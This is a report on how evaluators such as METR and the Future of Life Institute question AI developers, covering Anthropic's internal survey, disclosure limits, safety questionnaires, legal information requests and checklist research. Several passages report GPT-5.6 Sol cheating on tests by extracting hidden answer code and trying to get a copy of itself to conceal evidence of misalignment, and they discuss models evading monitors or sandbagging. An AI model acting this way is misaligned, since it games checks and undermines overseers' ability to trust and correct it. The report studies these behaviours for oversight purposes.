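METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) examines the survey. The most important question was whether Opus 4.6 could become a drop-in replacement for an entry-level Anthropic researcher within three months, given modest improvements to its tools and supporting software. The lowest answer available was "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)", so someone who put the chance at 1% had to tick the same box as someone who put it at 45%. If all sixteen respondents had put it at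 40%, Anthropic would have received sixteen reassuring answers and still faced a substantial risk.

Eleven employees chose the lowest option. Of the other five, three thought a replacement was likely within three months and two thought it was already possible. Anthropic contacted these five by direct message to clarify their answers. Anthropic said they had either been thinking of an easier or different threshold, or had become more pessimistic about the model on reflection. It then reported that none of the participants believed the model met the threshold.

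That summary was inaccurate. Anthropic told METR in correspondence that one of the five had never directly answered the question, although it thought this person "was clearly answering something different". METR (2026) said Anthropic had counted a missing response as a negative one. After the follow-ups, fifteen answers were below 50% and one person had given no direct answer.

Selective follow-up can bias a survey even if nobody applies pressure. Employees got a chance to correct their answer if they had said "likely" with too easy a threshold in mind, but not if they had said "unlikely" with too hard a threshold in mind, so corrections could only lower the apparent risk. METR was also concerned that employees might feel more pressure to give a low-risk answer in conversation than in a survey. It had no reason to think this pressure was strong here, but it had seen only summaries of the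 exchanges. The company questioned only the alarming answers, and they became reassuring, whereas in the case of Opus 4 an outsider had questioned a reassuring answer and the company's position became less comfortable.

The survey's wording may have pushed answers in the same direction. Its title was "Opus 4.6 ASL 4 AI R&D Survey", after a capability threshold in Anthropic's safety policy, and its opening line described it as a main input for ruling that threshold "out or in". The key question came under a heading about capabilities "that we don't expect to see in the next 3 months". METR did not object to telling staff the survey's purpose, but thought the title and opening could encourage answers that ruled the threshold out. It also thought the heading might anchor employees to low estimates. METR considered the framing, the follow-ups and the small sample minor issues.

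METR's significant concerns included the coarse answer scale and whether employees can accurately judge AI's effect on their work. In a randomised trial METR ran in 2025, experienced software developers took 19% longer on tasks when they could use AI tools, yet believed the tools had made them faster. The same error in Anthropic's survey would have exaggerated the model's abilities. But the staff also had to predict what the model could do with better tools, and METR was especially sceptical of such predictions from people who had not spent much time with the model.

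Even perfectly calibrated answers would have left a gap, because the survey covered only whether the model could fully replace a researcher. METR pointed out that AI progress could speed up massively if models did all the engineering and experiments while people still chose the research direction. An employee could therefore truthfully answer that the model could not replace a researcher, even if the company faced much of the danger the question was meant to rule out.

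METR concluded that the risk was very low but that Anthropic's evidence was "inadequate to establish this". If METR had seen only the original report, it would probably have disagreed with the report's conclusion. Anthropic's private correspondence helped, but METR still needed outside evidence, which came from its own tests and from months of public use without credible reports that the model had automated any dangerous field of research. Much of that evidence did not exist when Anthropic released the model, and a company deciding whether to release its next model will not have similar evidence about that model.

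The problems with the survey were easy to fix. METR recommended adding an option such as "<1% chance" or letting respondents enter any percentage, surveying more people, using neutral wording, and stating what access each participant had to the model and for how long. It also prepared an updated review, expecting Anthropic to correct the account of the missing answer.

### Who controls what the public learns

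METR worked under nondisclosure agreements, and the companies had a say over what it published:

| Review | The company's power over publication | Effect that METR reported |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 and 4.1, October 2025 | Anthropic reviewed the text before publication | No changes |
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, November 2025 | OpenAI had to approve the text and could legally block conclusions that relied on non-public information | No changes to conclusions or tone |
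| Claude Opus 4.6 on sabotage, early 2026 | Anthropic could request redactions or veto the whole review | METR rephrased one minor issue to reveal less |
| Claude Opus 4.6 on automated research, spring 2026 | Anthropic could request redactions or veto the whole review | No redactions |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, June 2026 | Same as for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max | No changes to conclusions or tone |

METR had an informal understanding with both companies that these checks were meant to protect confidential information. The two critical reviews of Opus 4.6 suggest that Anthropic kept to this, since it let METR publish an unfavourable judgement of its evidence. Anthropic also allowed METR to say publicly that a review was under way, so outsiders could have noticed if it never appeared. Still, a reviewer who knows the company can block publication may soften criticism in advance, and readers could not detect this.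 METR warned that its evaluation of GPT-5.1-Codex-Max was not "robust formal oversight", and said it aimed to limit Anthropic's future control to redactions.

The companies in these cases had also agreed to answer, so the cases are informative about how a willing developer handles questions, but much less so about one determined to mislead. There are few cases as well, though METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) added to them with a pilot assessment of the risks from AI agents used inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI.

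For the evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026, OpenAI updated its answers to key claims from that pilot's questionnaire. By then METR's tests were giving much less reliable results. The model cheated more often than any other public model METR had tested with the same setup, for example by extracting hidden code that contained the expected answer. METR estimated that the model could complete tasks of about 11 hours half the time if cheating counted as failure, and tasks of more than 270 hours if it counted as success. METR did not consider either estimate robust. It concluded from benchmark scores supplied by OpenAI, and from the long-term trend, that the model's software and research abilities were not significantly beyond the state of the art. The checklist had begun as a way to support METR's measurements, but here the measurements were too uncertain to do much to check the information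 OpenAI supplied.

OpenAI also told METR about incidents inside the company, including attempts by the model to get another copy of itself to conceal evidence of misalignment. METR found it reassuring that OpenAI had detected these incidents and shared them. A developer trying to look safe would have been less likely to volunteer them, so the disclosure is better evidence of candour than a report of no incidents would have been. METR added that it might worry more if future models misbehaved much less, because they could have learned to avoid detection. It wrote that evaluators cannot determine whether this has happened through traditional testing before release, because they would need deep access to a company's internal systems.

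## What do public questionnaires and legal information requests bring out?

METR kept the companies' answers to its checklists confidential, but anyone can read the answers to the survey behind the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), a twice-yearly scorecard of leading AI companies' safety practices. Outsiders can therefore compare one company's answers over time and different companies' answers to the same question.

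The institute is a nonprofit that works to reduce large-scale risks from technology, and companies know its views. One of the index's 37 indicators is whether a company has endorsed the institute's own call to prohibit superintelligence until there is broad scientific consensus that it is safe and controllable. A company that expects the institute to read its answers critically has some reason to be guarded.

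### How answers become grades

The survey has 34 questions, mostly multiple choice. Sixteen are about whistleblowing policies, six about outside testing before release, three about the use of models inside the company, and nine about safety practices, frameworks and teams. Some are specific enough that a record could contradict the answer. For example, one asks how long an outside evaluator had continuous access to the model, and another asks whether the company has successfully tested a rapid worldwide rollback of a model in the past 12 months. Others ask what the company plans or supports.

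None of the questions cover how many safety incidents the company has had or how many concerns its staff have reported. A company could give the same answers about its whistleblowing policy whether its reporting channel works well or nobody uses it.

In its *FLI AI Safety Index 2025 Survey* (2025), the Future of Life Institute allows companies to skip any question that is difficult or inconvenient. It also tells them not to share confidential information, because it publishes all the answers. This rules out many of the training details that METR obtained under nondisclosure agreements.

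Institute staff put the answers into grading sheets, alongside company documents, news reports and benchmark results. In 2026, seven outside experts graded the companies in six domains. Each expert covered the domains closest to their own field and decided how much weight to give each indicator. The overall grade is the average across domains. The institute says it cannot verify companies' claims and "must assume official reports are truthful". A false answer could therefore earn as much credit as a true one, unless it conflicts with something already public.

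### OpenAI's answers half a year apart

OpenAI answered the survey in late 2025, for the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025), and again in spring 2026. Some answers changed, but many did not:

| Subject | Late 2025 | Spring 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| People the whistleblowing policy protects from retaliation | Two of the six groups listed | Five of the six, but not former employees |
| Concerns the policy explicitly covers | Four of the five listed, but not misleading statements to outsiders | Same |
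| Timing of outside safety tests | After broad use inside the company | Same |
| Written policy to notify authorities if a model exceeds the company's own limit for acceptable risk | None | Same |
| Safety requirements for broad internal use | "Other": extra safeguards for models at the "Critical" capability level | "Other": a description of how OpenAI monitors its internal coding agents |
| Specific safeguards for internal use | "See answer to Q24, above" | Same |

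A copied answer may still be true, since a policy may not change in six months, but the reader cannot tell whether anyone checked. The reference to question 24 was also more informative in 2026 than in 2025. OpenAI named none of the listed safeguards in its 2025 answer to that question. In its 2026 answer, it described a monitoring system, which covers part of the list, but did not say whether it restricts staff access to models without safety training or keeps logs for at least 30 days.

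Small edits to a repeated answer can matter. OpenAI gave almost the same description of its emergency response in 2025 and 2026, citing its rollback of an update that had made GPT-4o, an earlier model, overly flattering. In 2025 OpenAI wrote that it had used the rollback mechanism "within the last year", and in 2026 it wrote "last year". The rollback took place in late April 2025, and OpenAI's second reply mentions something it published in early May 2026, so by then the rollback fell outside the question's 12-month window. The new wording is accurate, and OpenAI ticked "Other" rather than the box for a recent test, but a hurried reader could mistake the old event for a recent one.

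More precise questions brought out more about outside testers. The Future of Life Institute's survey asks whether the company commissioned tests from at least one organisation with no financial or governance ties to it. In answers published in summer 2025, OpenAI said yes and added that it had paid some private consultants. Its answer in late 2025 left out the payments. When the institute added a question about each tester's ties in 2026, OpenAI listed METR and two government bodies, the US CAISI and the UK AI Security Institute, as having no financial ties. It listed three private testers, Apollo Research, SecureBio and Irregular, only as having no governance ties. Its earlier "yes" was still true, because the question required only one independent tester, but readers could not tell from it which testers were independent.

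OpenAI also did not tick the box, in either round, that covers staff reports of misleading statements to regulators, evaluators or the public, and of gaps between public claims and internal practice. Anthropic and Meta ticked it in 2026. Such reports could expose a false answer to a questionnaire like this one. OpenAI's policy may still protect many of these reports, because it covers violations of the law.

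Unflattering answers are the most credible. OpenAI had little to gain by saying that outside tests came after broad internal use, and the institute later recommended that the company evaluate the risks of internal use beforehand. Similarly, xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, answered "No" in late 2025 to the survey question of whether it had a plan for keeping human-level AI controllable, safe and beneficial. Multiple-choice questions can draw out such admissions because they leave less room for a general description, although a company can still avoid the specific options by choosing "Other".

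### When a tick and a comment disagree

A company's comments sometimes correct the box it ticked. In summer 2025 Zhipu AI, a Chinese company now called Z.ai, ticked "Yes" for outside testing but commented that it intended to share its model with independent organisations, which it preferred not to name. Anyone counting only the ticks would have counted this intention as a test. Zhipu named a Chinese body, CAICT, in late 2025, and answered in 2026 that it had commissioned no such testing. The questions concerned different models, so all three answers may be accurate. xAI answered "No" in summer 2025 and "Yes" in late 2025, without naming any testers, and did not reply in 2026.

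In 2026 Google DeepMind ticked a box to state that it had changed its model after the final safety evaluations and had described all the changes in its documentation. In its comment, it explained that the changes were very minor and that the summary for the model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, did not mention them. It added that it considered an earlier model, 3.0 Pro, its last "new" flagship for this purpose, and that the full report on that model gave more detail. The comment was more accurate than the tick. The published table also prints this comment under OpenAI's name, almost certainly by mistake, so readers cannot tell what OpenAI answered.

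### Would the survey have revealed the incidents?

In May 2026 OpenAI disclosed that it had accidentally graded the chain of thought of some released models during training, an error similar to Anthropic's. It said it had fixed the problem and found no clear evidence that the models' reasoning had become harder to monitor. OpenAI mentioned the error in its survey reply, in a comment on a question about which principles it supported. It had ticked the principle that developers should be cautious about putting training pressure on a model's reasoning, but readers could not have learned of the error from that answer alone.

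Even a direct question about training pressure would have revealed the error only after somebody had found it. The survey comment does not show that OpenAI's assurance to METR about training pressure on GPT-5.1-Codex-Max was false, because it does not name the affected models and because accidental grading differs from a deliberate penalty. It would be more useful to ask when someone last inspected the data the grading system received, and what they found.

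The survey would probably not have revealed the incidents with GPT-5.6 Sol that OpenAI reported to METR either. Its questions on internal use cover the timing of tests, the level of testing required and the safeguards in place. In reply, OpenAI described a monitor that reads its coding agents' full conversations, including their reasoning, and flags actions that may go against the user's intent or company policy. The reply does not cover what the monitor has caught. A question about the number and type of confirmed alerts would have come closer to revealing the incidents.

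Sometimes the developer does not have the answer. The Future of Life Institute says that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, was asked about the company's possible role in a military strike that reportedly killed around 120 children, and replied that he did not know how the military had used the system. The survey has no question on military use, although the index began grading it in 2026. Such a question could not have established what happened if only the military knew.

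### What silence does to a comparison

Five of eight companies replied in late 2025 and five of nine in 2026, so the response rate fell from 62.5% to 55.6%. The respondents also changed:

| Round | Replied | Did not reply |
|---|---|---|
| Late 2025 | Anthropic, Google DeepMind, OpenAI, xAI, Z.ai | Alibaba Cloud, DeepSeek, Meta |
| Spring 2026 | Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, OpenAI, Z.ai | Alibaba Cloud, DeepSeek, Mistral, xAI |

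In 2026 every company that replied ranked above every company that did not. Those that replied averaged 1.83 on a scale where an A is worth 4, and the others averaged 0.58. Meta started replying and rose from sixth place to fourth, while xAI stopped and fell from fourth to seventh. But replying probably explains only part of this, because companies with more to report are also more willing to answer. Meta had also published a more detailed safety framework, and the institute's experts found large gaps in xAI's testing.

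Replying also counts directly towards the grade, as one of ten indicators in the information-sharing domain. If an expert weighted the ten equally, moving from the bottom to the top on this indicator would add 0.4 points in that domain and about 0.07 overall. That is too little to explain the gap between Anthropic and Mistral, but Z.ai beat Alibaba by only 0.01 and may have done so only because it filled in the form.

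The response rate also overstates how much the companies answered. In 2026, Z.ai and Google DeepMind skipped the whistleblowing section by reporting no changes since the previous year. In late 2025, Z.ai had said it preferred not to answer. Only three of the nine companies therefore gave new answers to this section, which makes up nearly half of the survey.

Missing answers make industry-wide figures very uncertain. In 2026, three of the nine companies said they had released the same model version that went through the final safety evaluations. Google DeepMind said it had not, OpenAI's answer is missing because of the apparent misprint, and four companies did not reply. The true number could be anywhere from three to eight. A headline that "three of five respondents" released the tested version would omit this range.

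Researchers can score documents that companies have already published without needing a reply. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier AI Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) scored the frameworks of twelve companies on 65 weighted criteria, supporting each score with a quotation and reasoning. Scores ranged from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, with a median of 18%. A company that adopted the best practices found across the twelve frameworks would score 51%. This method has its own selection problem, because it leaves out companies that have published no framework. It also measures what companies promise, which may differ from what they do.

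### Questionnaires that companies give themselves

Many companies that build or use AI now fill in online questionnaires to find out which duties they have under the AI Act, the European Union's main law on AI. Tao, Kahraman and colleagues (2026), in *An Empirical Study and Assessment of EU AI Act Compliance Checkers*, found 45 such tools and studied 12. Six are branching questionnaires, in which each answer determines the next question, and two are questionnaires with the same questions for everyone. Two others are chatbots, and two analyse technical material, such as a model's documentation or test results. The researchers ran six invented cases, ranging from an email spam filter to software that reads employees' emotions, through the eight questionnaires and collected 48 reports.

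The researchers did not calculate how often the tools agreed, but their examples show that small differences can change the result. One questionnaire asks about "real-time biometric identification" and classifies any system that uses it as prohibited. Another asks only about remote identification in public places for law enforcement, which is closer to what the Act bans. A private company using the technology could answer both truthfully, and only the first would classify its system as prohibited. A chatbot classified the same system as prohibited when it ran on GPT-4o and, correctly, as high-risk when it ran on GPT-5. In another conversation, a chatbot switched from "prohibited" to "high-risk" after the user objected. The user was right in that case, but a company could also push for a wrong classification.

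None of the 12 tools visibly checked whether a user's answers were complete or consistent. Ten covered the rules on prohibited and high-risk systems, but only four or five covered each of the duties that high-risk systems must meet, such as risk management, record-keeping and cybersecurity. None of the branching questionnaires covered these duties. A few questions can establish what a system is for, but checking how a company manages its data requires evidence. The reports were also vague. On average, 65% of their sentences contained a hedging word or phrase, such as "may".

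Tao and colleagues conclude that companies should use these tools for initial orientation and not as evidence of compliance. The same applies to a customer who receives a report from a supplier that used such a tool, because the report contains the supplier's own unchecked answers, sometimes converted into a score.

### When the law requires an answer

A regulator can require companies to answer. In the United States, section 6(b) of the Federal Trade Commission Act lets the FTC, which enforces consumer protection and competition law, order companies to answer written questions, under oath if it chooses. In September 2025 it sent orders about companion chatbots to seven companies, including OpenAI, Meta and xAI, asking among other things how they test for and monitor harm to children. xAI could ignore the institute's survey the following spring, but it had to answer the FTC. However, the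 FTC generally keeps the answers confidential, so the public cannot compare them as it can survey replies.

Under Article 91 of the AI Act, the European Commission can require the provider of a general-purpose model to hand over documents and any other information needed to assess whether the provider complies with the Act. The Commission must state the purpose of its request, specify the information and set a deadline. Under Article 101, a provider that intentionally or negligently fails to comply with the request, or supplies incorrect, incomplete or misleading information, can be fined up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Commission has been able to impose these fines since August 2026.

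The words "incomplete" and "negligently" matter most here. A reply that refers the reader to an earlier answer carries no risk in a voluntary survey, but it could lead to a fine if the request is formal. A company also has reason to search its records before answering, because it could be fined for an honest mistake, like Anthropic's first answer about chain of thought, if it had been careless. But a provider can fully answer a narrow request that doesn't cover the main problem.

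California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, prohibits developers of the most advanced models from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risks from their models or about how they manage those risks. Statements made reasonably and in good faith are exempt. The ban covers voluntary statements, so it could plausibly apply to survey answers. But it does not require companies to answer surveys, and a cautious company may decide it is safer not to.

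The maximum penalty under SB 53 is $1 million per violation. If a false statement had a 5% chance of being discovered, the expected fine would be at most $50,000, which is trivial for a leading AI company. Under the AI Act, a company with a turnover of €10 billion could be fined up to €300 million, so the expected fine at the same odds would be up to €15 million. In both cases, the company would also face legal costs and damage to its reputation.

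SB 53 also penalises large developers for breaking their own safety frameworks, although Stelling and colleagues note that it is legally unclear what counts as a violation. This could discourage developers from making specific promises. Most of the frameworks they scored already use phrases such as "may consider" or "as appropriate" for important decisions, including whether to pause development, which makes those commitments hard to break.

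SB 53 took effect between the two rounds of the Future of Life Institute's survey, so the answers allow a rough before-and-after comparison. There are signs that the law changed what companies write down. In 2026 Meta said it was developing a procedure for staff to report any "specific and substantial danger to the public health or safety" from catastrophic risk, which closely follows the wording of SB 53's whistleblower protections. The institute also found that five companies had published or updated fuller safety frameworks as legal deadlines approached, though some still lacked measurable thresholds or independent audits.

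None of this shows that penalties make answers more accurate. Meta had not replied to the previous survey, so there is no earlier answer to compare with, and OpenAI may have extended its whistleblower protections for other reasons. A proper test would check the same companies' answers against internal records, with and without a penalty for wrong answers, but the survey provides no such records.

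## Does a list of questions help the reviewer find faults?

Even a truthful and complete answer is of little use if the reviewer misses the problem it reveals. A list of questions might remind reviewers of things they would otherwise forget, but it may also keep them from looking at anything else. Researchers have tested such lists with auditors looking for fraud and software developers looking for mistakes in technical documents. In these experiments, general lists often failed to help and sometimes made reviewers perform worse. Narrower instructions that gave each reviewer a different job worked better, though not in every experiment.

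### Fraud questionnaires in auditing

Auditors often use a "red flag" questionnaire to assess the risk of fraud. It lists warning signs, such as a company that one person controls or unrealistic sales targets, and the auditor marks each as present or absent. Wood's *The impact of decision aid use on the dilution effect* describes an experiment, published by Pincus in 1989, that tested such a questionnaire. When the company in the case was honest, the questionnaire had no significant effect on auditors' estimates of the risk. When the company had committed fraud, which the questionnaire was meant to help detect, it made the estimates worse, as auditors who used it rated the risk lower than auditors who didn't.

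Asare and Wright (2004) found a similar effect in *The Effectiveness of Alternative Risk Assessment and Program Planning Tools*. They asked 69 auditors to rate the risk in a real fraud case, which had led to SEC enforcement action, and then plan an investigation. Auditors who had a standard risk checklist rated the risk lower than those who did not. Those who had a standard audit programme, a ready-made list of procedures, planned a less effective investigation than those who started from nothing, judged against a benchmark validated by a panel of experts. They were also no more willing to consult fraud specialists. Auditors who rated the risk higher did not plan better procedures, but they were keener to consult specialists. A checklist that lowers the rating may therefore make the reviewer less likely to seek expert help.

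The results of Wood's own experiment are less clear. She recruited 140 auditors from four large firms, who averaged just over three years' experience, and asked them to rate the likelihood of fraud at a fictional textbook publisher on a scale from 0 to 9. In the high-risk version of the case, managers' pay depended on aggressive sales goals and the chief executive's family dominated the board. In the low-risk version, managers had fixed salaries and six of the seven directors were outsiders. About half the auditors first received a 19-item questionnaire. Some also read irrelevant details, for example that the company had dropped one of its 11 holidays.

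The irrelevant details lowered the ratings of auditors with the questionnaire by 0.63 points on average, and raised the ratings of those without it by 0.15. Wood concludes that the questionnaire made auditors more susceptible to "dilution", in which irrelevant information weakens the effect of relevant information. The statistical support is modest, because she tested only for a difference in the direction she had predicted and got a p-value of 0.04. The more usual two-sided test would give about 0.08.

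Her averages also differ from Pincus's result. In the high-risk version, auditors with the questionnaire gave an average rating of about 6.7, against 6.3 for those without it. In the low-risk version, the averages were 5.2 and 5.5. The auditors with the questionnaire distinguished somewhat better between the two companies. Wood did not test this difference and it may be due to chance, but it is a reason not to treat the harm from fraud questionnaires as settled.

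### Why a list can lower the estimate of risk

One explanation is that reviewers stop looking once they have answered every question. Pincus suggested that auditors with the questionnaire may have considered fewer relevant signs than those without it. This matters more for fraud than for honest mistakes, because someone planning a fraud can find out what auditors usually look for and avoid it.

Another explanation is that a long row of "no" answers is reassuring. Suppose one warning sign on a 19-item list is twenty times as common in fraudulent companies as in honest ones, and the other 18 are equally common in both. An auditor who starts with a 1% estimate of fraud and finds only the first sign should raise the estimate to about 17%. But the completed form has 18 answers that look reassuring and one that looks worrying, so an auditor who goes by the overall impression could easily conclude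 that the company is safer than average. Pincus also suggested that auditors without the questionnaire may have concentrated on bad signs, while those with it also gave weight to good and neutral ones.

Filling in a form may also make reviewers less critical in general. *Disclosure Checklists and Bias in Audit Judgments* (van Rinsum, Maas and Stolker, 2013) tested this on 55 auditors at a large firm in the Netherlands. The auditors judged two accounting methods that were aggressive but did not clearly break the rules. Half the auditors first completed a checklist on whether the accounts contained all the required disclosures, which had no bearing on whether the methods were acceptable. These auditors still gave the methods higher average ratings, 6.22 and 5.78 on an eleven-point scale, compared with 4.21 for both methods among the other auditors.

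Reassuring answers do not seem to explain this result. Some auditors wrongly marked required disclosures as missing, but the number they marked did not correlate with how acceptable they found the methods. van Rinsum and colleagues argue that ticking boxes leads auditors to think less critically. The effect was stronger when auditors were told that the company's management had hired them than when they were told that an independent committee had. The version published later, *Disclosure Checklists and Auditors’ Judgments of Aggressive Accounting* (van Rinsum, Maas and Stolker, 2017), emphasises the narrower finding that the checklist makes auditors more prone to favour the client, particularly when management appoints them.

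Evaluators of AI companies face a similar temptation. A reviewer who has just confirmed that a company's safety framework has a section on every required topic may be too lenient about the risk thresholds in those sections. The effect was strongest among auditors hired by management, and AI developers likewise usually choose which evaluators to invite.

Boritz and Timoshenko (2014), in *On the Use of Checklists in Auditing*, reply that researchers have mostly tested bad checklists. Some of the criticism concerns generic lists for which a single auditor fills in the answers and weighs them by personal judgement. They recommend fitting the list to the client and the task, and combining the answers with a formal model. The model would give each answer a weight in advance, so that 18 uninformative answers could not outweigh an informative one. Their proposal draws on a review of earlier research,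 and they say only that such changes "could" make fraud checklists more effective.

Some of the experiments that van Rinsum and colleagues cite support this reply. In one, auditors with a questionnaire about a company's internal controls found more weaknesses than auditors without it. In another, a plain checklist did not improve auditors' estimates of the probability of fraud, but a more advanced expert system helped them tell fraudulent companies from honest ones. The questionnaire may have worked because auditors know most of the controls a company should have and can look for each in turn. A list is less useful for estimating the chance of something nobody thought to include.

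### Checklists and scenarios in software inspection

Software developers often inspect a program's specification, which sets out what the program must do, before anyone writes the code. Porter, Votta and Basili compared ways of inspecting specifications in an experiment with 48 graduate students (*Comparing detection methods for software requirements inspections*, 1995). Porter and Votta repeated the experiment with 18 professional developers at Lucent Technologies, a telecommunications company (*Comparing Detection Methods For Software Requirements Inspections*).

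The participants worked in teams of three on two specifications, one for a car's cruise control and one for a system that monitors the water level in a steam generator. The researchers knew of 26 faults in the first and 42 in the second. They had not planted any of them. Each person spent up to two hours reading alone, and the team then met to compile a joint list of faults. Teams used one of three methods:

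- **No checklist.** All three readers had a general description of the types of fault and looked for everything.
- **Checklist.** All three readers also had the same list of detailed questions, taken from checklists used in industry. One example is "Are all interfaces clearly defined?"
- **Scenarios.** Each reader followed a step-by-step procedure for a different type of fault: inconsistent data, incorrect functions, or missing and ambiguous functions.

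The averages below come from the team results that Porter and Votta published.

| Participants | Inspections | Faults found with no checklist | Faults found with the checklist | Faults found with scenarios |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Students | 32 | 37% | 33% | 51% |
| Professionals | 12 | 25% | 16% | 38% |

The difference between using a checklist and using none could easily have been due to chance among the students, but among the professionals the checklist was significantly worse. Each figure for the professionals comes from only four inspections, however, so this is weak evidence that checklists do harm. The advantage of scenarios was statistically significant in both groups.

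The scenarios did better even though they covered only about half of the faults that the checklist covered. Porter and Votta's explanation is that readers with identical, general instructions leave the same gaps and duplicate each other's work. Three readers who each find a quarter of the faults will together find only a quarter if they always find the same ones, but about 58% if their findings are independent. Giving readers different tasks moves the team's total towards 58%, or higher.

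The scenarios also required more work. After a quick look, anyone can answer "yes" when asked whether all interfaces are clearly defined. One scenario includes an instruction that begins "Identify at least one function that uses", and a reader can't write an answer without finding such a function.

We cannot tell from the experiments which of these differences mattered, because the scenarios were at once more specific, more active and divided among the readers. It would have helped to include teams of three who all used the same scenario, or who divided an ordinary checklist between them. Teams that started with scenarios also had to use them in both rounds, because the training might have affected how they used the other methods. Porter and Votta acknowledge that they therefore could not tell whether these teams were simply better.

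In Italy, Lanubile and Visaggio (1997) independently repeated the experiment with materials from the original researchers and found no evidence that scenarios worked better (*A Replicated Experiment to Assess Requirements Inspection Techniques*). They had difficulty applying the materials in a setting with different cultures and skills, which may explain the different result. Porter and Votta also suspected that scenarios would have to be tailored to each workplace. If so, an evaluator would need to adapt a detailed procedure that worked elsewhere before using it.

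Counting the experiments for and against does not settle the question. In *What do we know about perspective-based reading*, Ciolkowski (2009) discusses a related method in which reviewers read a document from different points of view. He argues that narrative summaries of software experiments make it hard to judge objectively whether a method works and how large its effect is. The scenario experiments suggest that dividing the work is promising, but the gains Porter and Votta measured should not be expected everywhere.

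Porter and Votta and the Italian group agreed that team meetings did not increase the number of faults found. In the professional teams, the average meeting found 5.0% of the known faults for the first time but lost 6.7% that a reviewer had already found alone. Porter and Votta suggest that colleagues talked reviewers out of some faults, or that reviewers forgot them or could not reconstruct them. A team questioning a developer could avoid most of these losses by keeping each member's notes and requiring a reason for every concern it drops.

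### A successful checklist and its test

The best-known evidence for checklists comes from surgery. In 2009 Haynes and colleagues reported that deaths and complications fell after eight hospitals introduced the World Health Organization's surgical checklist, which has the operating team pause at set points to confirm details such as the patient's identity and the planned procedure. But in 2014 Urbach and colleagues found no significant fall in deaths after hospitals across Ontario, Canada, adopted surgical checklists.

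Both studies compared patients before and after the change, so other changes over the same period could have hidden a benefit or falsely suggested one. The checklists may also have been introduced differently, since eight hospitals in a research project probably had more help and enthusiasm than hospitals across an entire province. Someone can also tick the boxes afterwards even if the team never stopped to confirm the patient's name, so a hospital can report near-perfect compliance without changing what happens in the operating room.

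The evidence on medical checklists is mixed. Burian, Clebone and Dismukes (2018), in *More than a tick box*, recommend designing them around the people who use them and paying attention to every stage from the first idea to the checklist's retirement. An evaluator of AI companies could likewise retire a question that every developer answers the same way.

The surgical checklist is also used for an easier task than a questionnaire about AI safety. Surgeons already know which steps they must not forget, and the team can carry out a missed step as soon as someone notices it. An evaluator is often looking for a problem that nobody has identified. A checklist like the surgical one would better suit the routine parts of an evaluation, such as confirming that the tested model is the version the company plans to release.

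### From documents to developers

Reviewers in the software experiments examined a fixed specification, whereas an AI developer's staff can explain a problem, correct it or avoid discussing it during the review. The researchers also had a list of known faults, so they could calculate what share each team had found. Nobody has such a list for an AI company, so an evaluator who finds three problems does not know how many others there are. Finally, the detection rates did not count false alarms. These matter little in an experiment, but an evaluator who raises many of them may use up the developer's time and patience.

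*Testing an Intervention to Improve Audit Inquiry Quality* (Buchanan, Hamilton and colleagues, 2024), a preliminary working paper, describes an experiment closer to an evaluator's situation. In it, 71 auditors questioned a company's financial controller over Zoom about whether its best-selling product had become obsolete. Actors with accounting experience played the controller. One group of auditors knew beforehand that a competitor had just launched a product that might be technologically superior. A second group did not know this, but first listed facts the controller might know that would suggest obsolescence. A third group neither knew about the launch nor made a list. All the auditors planned at least three questions.

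The auditors who wrote down possible warning signs asked more specific questions about the product than the third group did. The researchers found no difference in specificity between these questions and those of the auditors who knew about the competitor. The auditors who wrote down warning signs also planned more questions that assumed a problem existed, but this difference disappeared in the conversation, perhaps because such questions feel confrontational. The researchers measured the quality of the questions, so the result does not show that the auditors would have uncovered more.

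Unlike auditors working from a red-flag questionnaire, the auditors in this exercise made their own list for one particular problem, before they heard any answers, and used it to think of questions. An evaluator could do the same with a developer's claim that it never put training pressure on a model's chain of thought. If the claim were false, there might be a grading system that received the full transcript, a sudden change in how the model wrote its reasoning, or an engineer who had reported a bug. Each possibility suggests a question that is harder to answer with a general assurance.

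Specific guidance also helped experienced auditors judge statements that chief executives had made on conference calls. In *Improving Experienced Auditors’ Detection of Deception in CEO Narratives* (2016), auditors were less accurate about companies that had committed fraud than about honest ones, unless the researchers first told them that negative emotion was a sign of deception. This one relevant cue improved their judgement, whereas the long lists in the fraud experiments often did not. However, a cue that works on executives' spoken statements may not work on written answers that a company's lawyers have edited.

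Who writes the list may also matter. NC State's *Study Finds Blind Spot for Some Auditors Who Use Tech-Based Fraud Tests* (2025) reports that auditors were less likely to follow up on red flags from data analysis if they had not helped develop the tests. An evaluator who inherits a questionnaire from a regulator may similarly record a worrying answer without pursuing it. Having evaluators write some of the questions might help, but the finding concerns computer-based tests of financial data and may not apply equally to interviews.

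An evaluator who starts a repeat review from last year's completed form could also carry the old judgement forward, much as OpenAI carried old text forward in its repeated survey answers. Audit firms often give staff forms that already contain the previous year's evidence and risk ratings. According to *Mitigating Workpaper Default Effects That Impair Auditors’ Risk Assessment Accuracy*, this makes auditors less accurate about risks that have changed, because last year's rating becomes the default. Evaluators would reduce this risk by rating the new answers before looking at the old ones, and they could still compare the two afterwards.

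Specific questions have the broadest support of the features that seemed to help, since they appear in the software experiments, the interviews with the controller and the judgements of executives' statements. Active work has less support, which comes from the scenarios, the exercise before the interview and an experiment cited by van Rinsum and colleagues. In that experiment, auditors had to think about the harm that could follow from a favourable opinion, and this made them more willing to insist that a reluctant client write down the value of obsolete stock. Dividing the work among reviewers has support only from the scenario experiments, where it was combined with the other two features.

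Evaluators reviewing an AI developer could divide the work so that one checks what the grading system received during training, another compares the tested model with the versions in use, and a third looks for incidents that staff reported. But some faults become visible only when someone puts the answers together. If one evaluator had searched the GPT-5.1-Codex-Max transcripts for deliberate underperformance and another had handled OpenAI's assurance about training pressure, both could have done their jobs well without noticing that the search result depended on the assurance. At least one person therefore has to trace how the claims depend on each other, which is a central task in reviewing a safety case.

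## How do safety case reviewers question a developer, and what do they catch?

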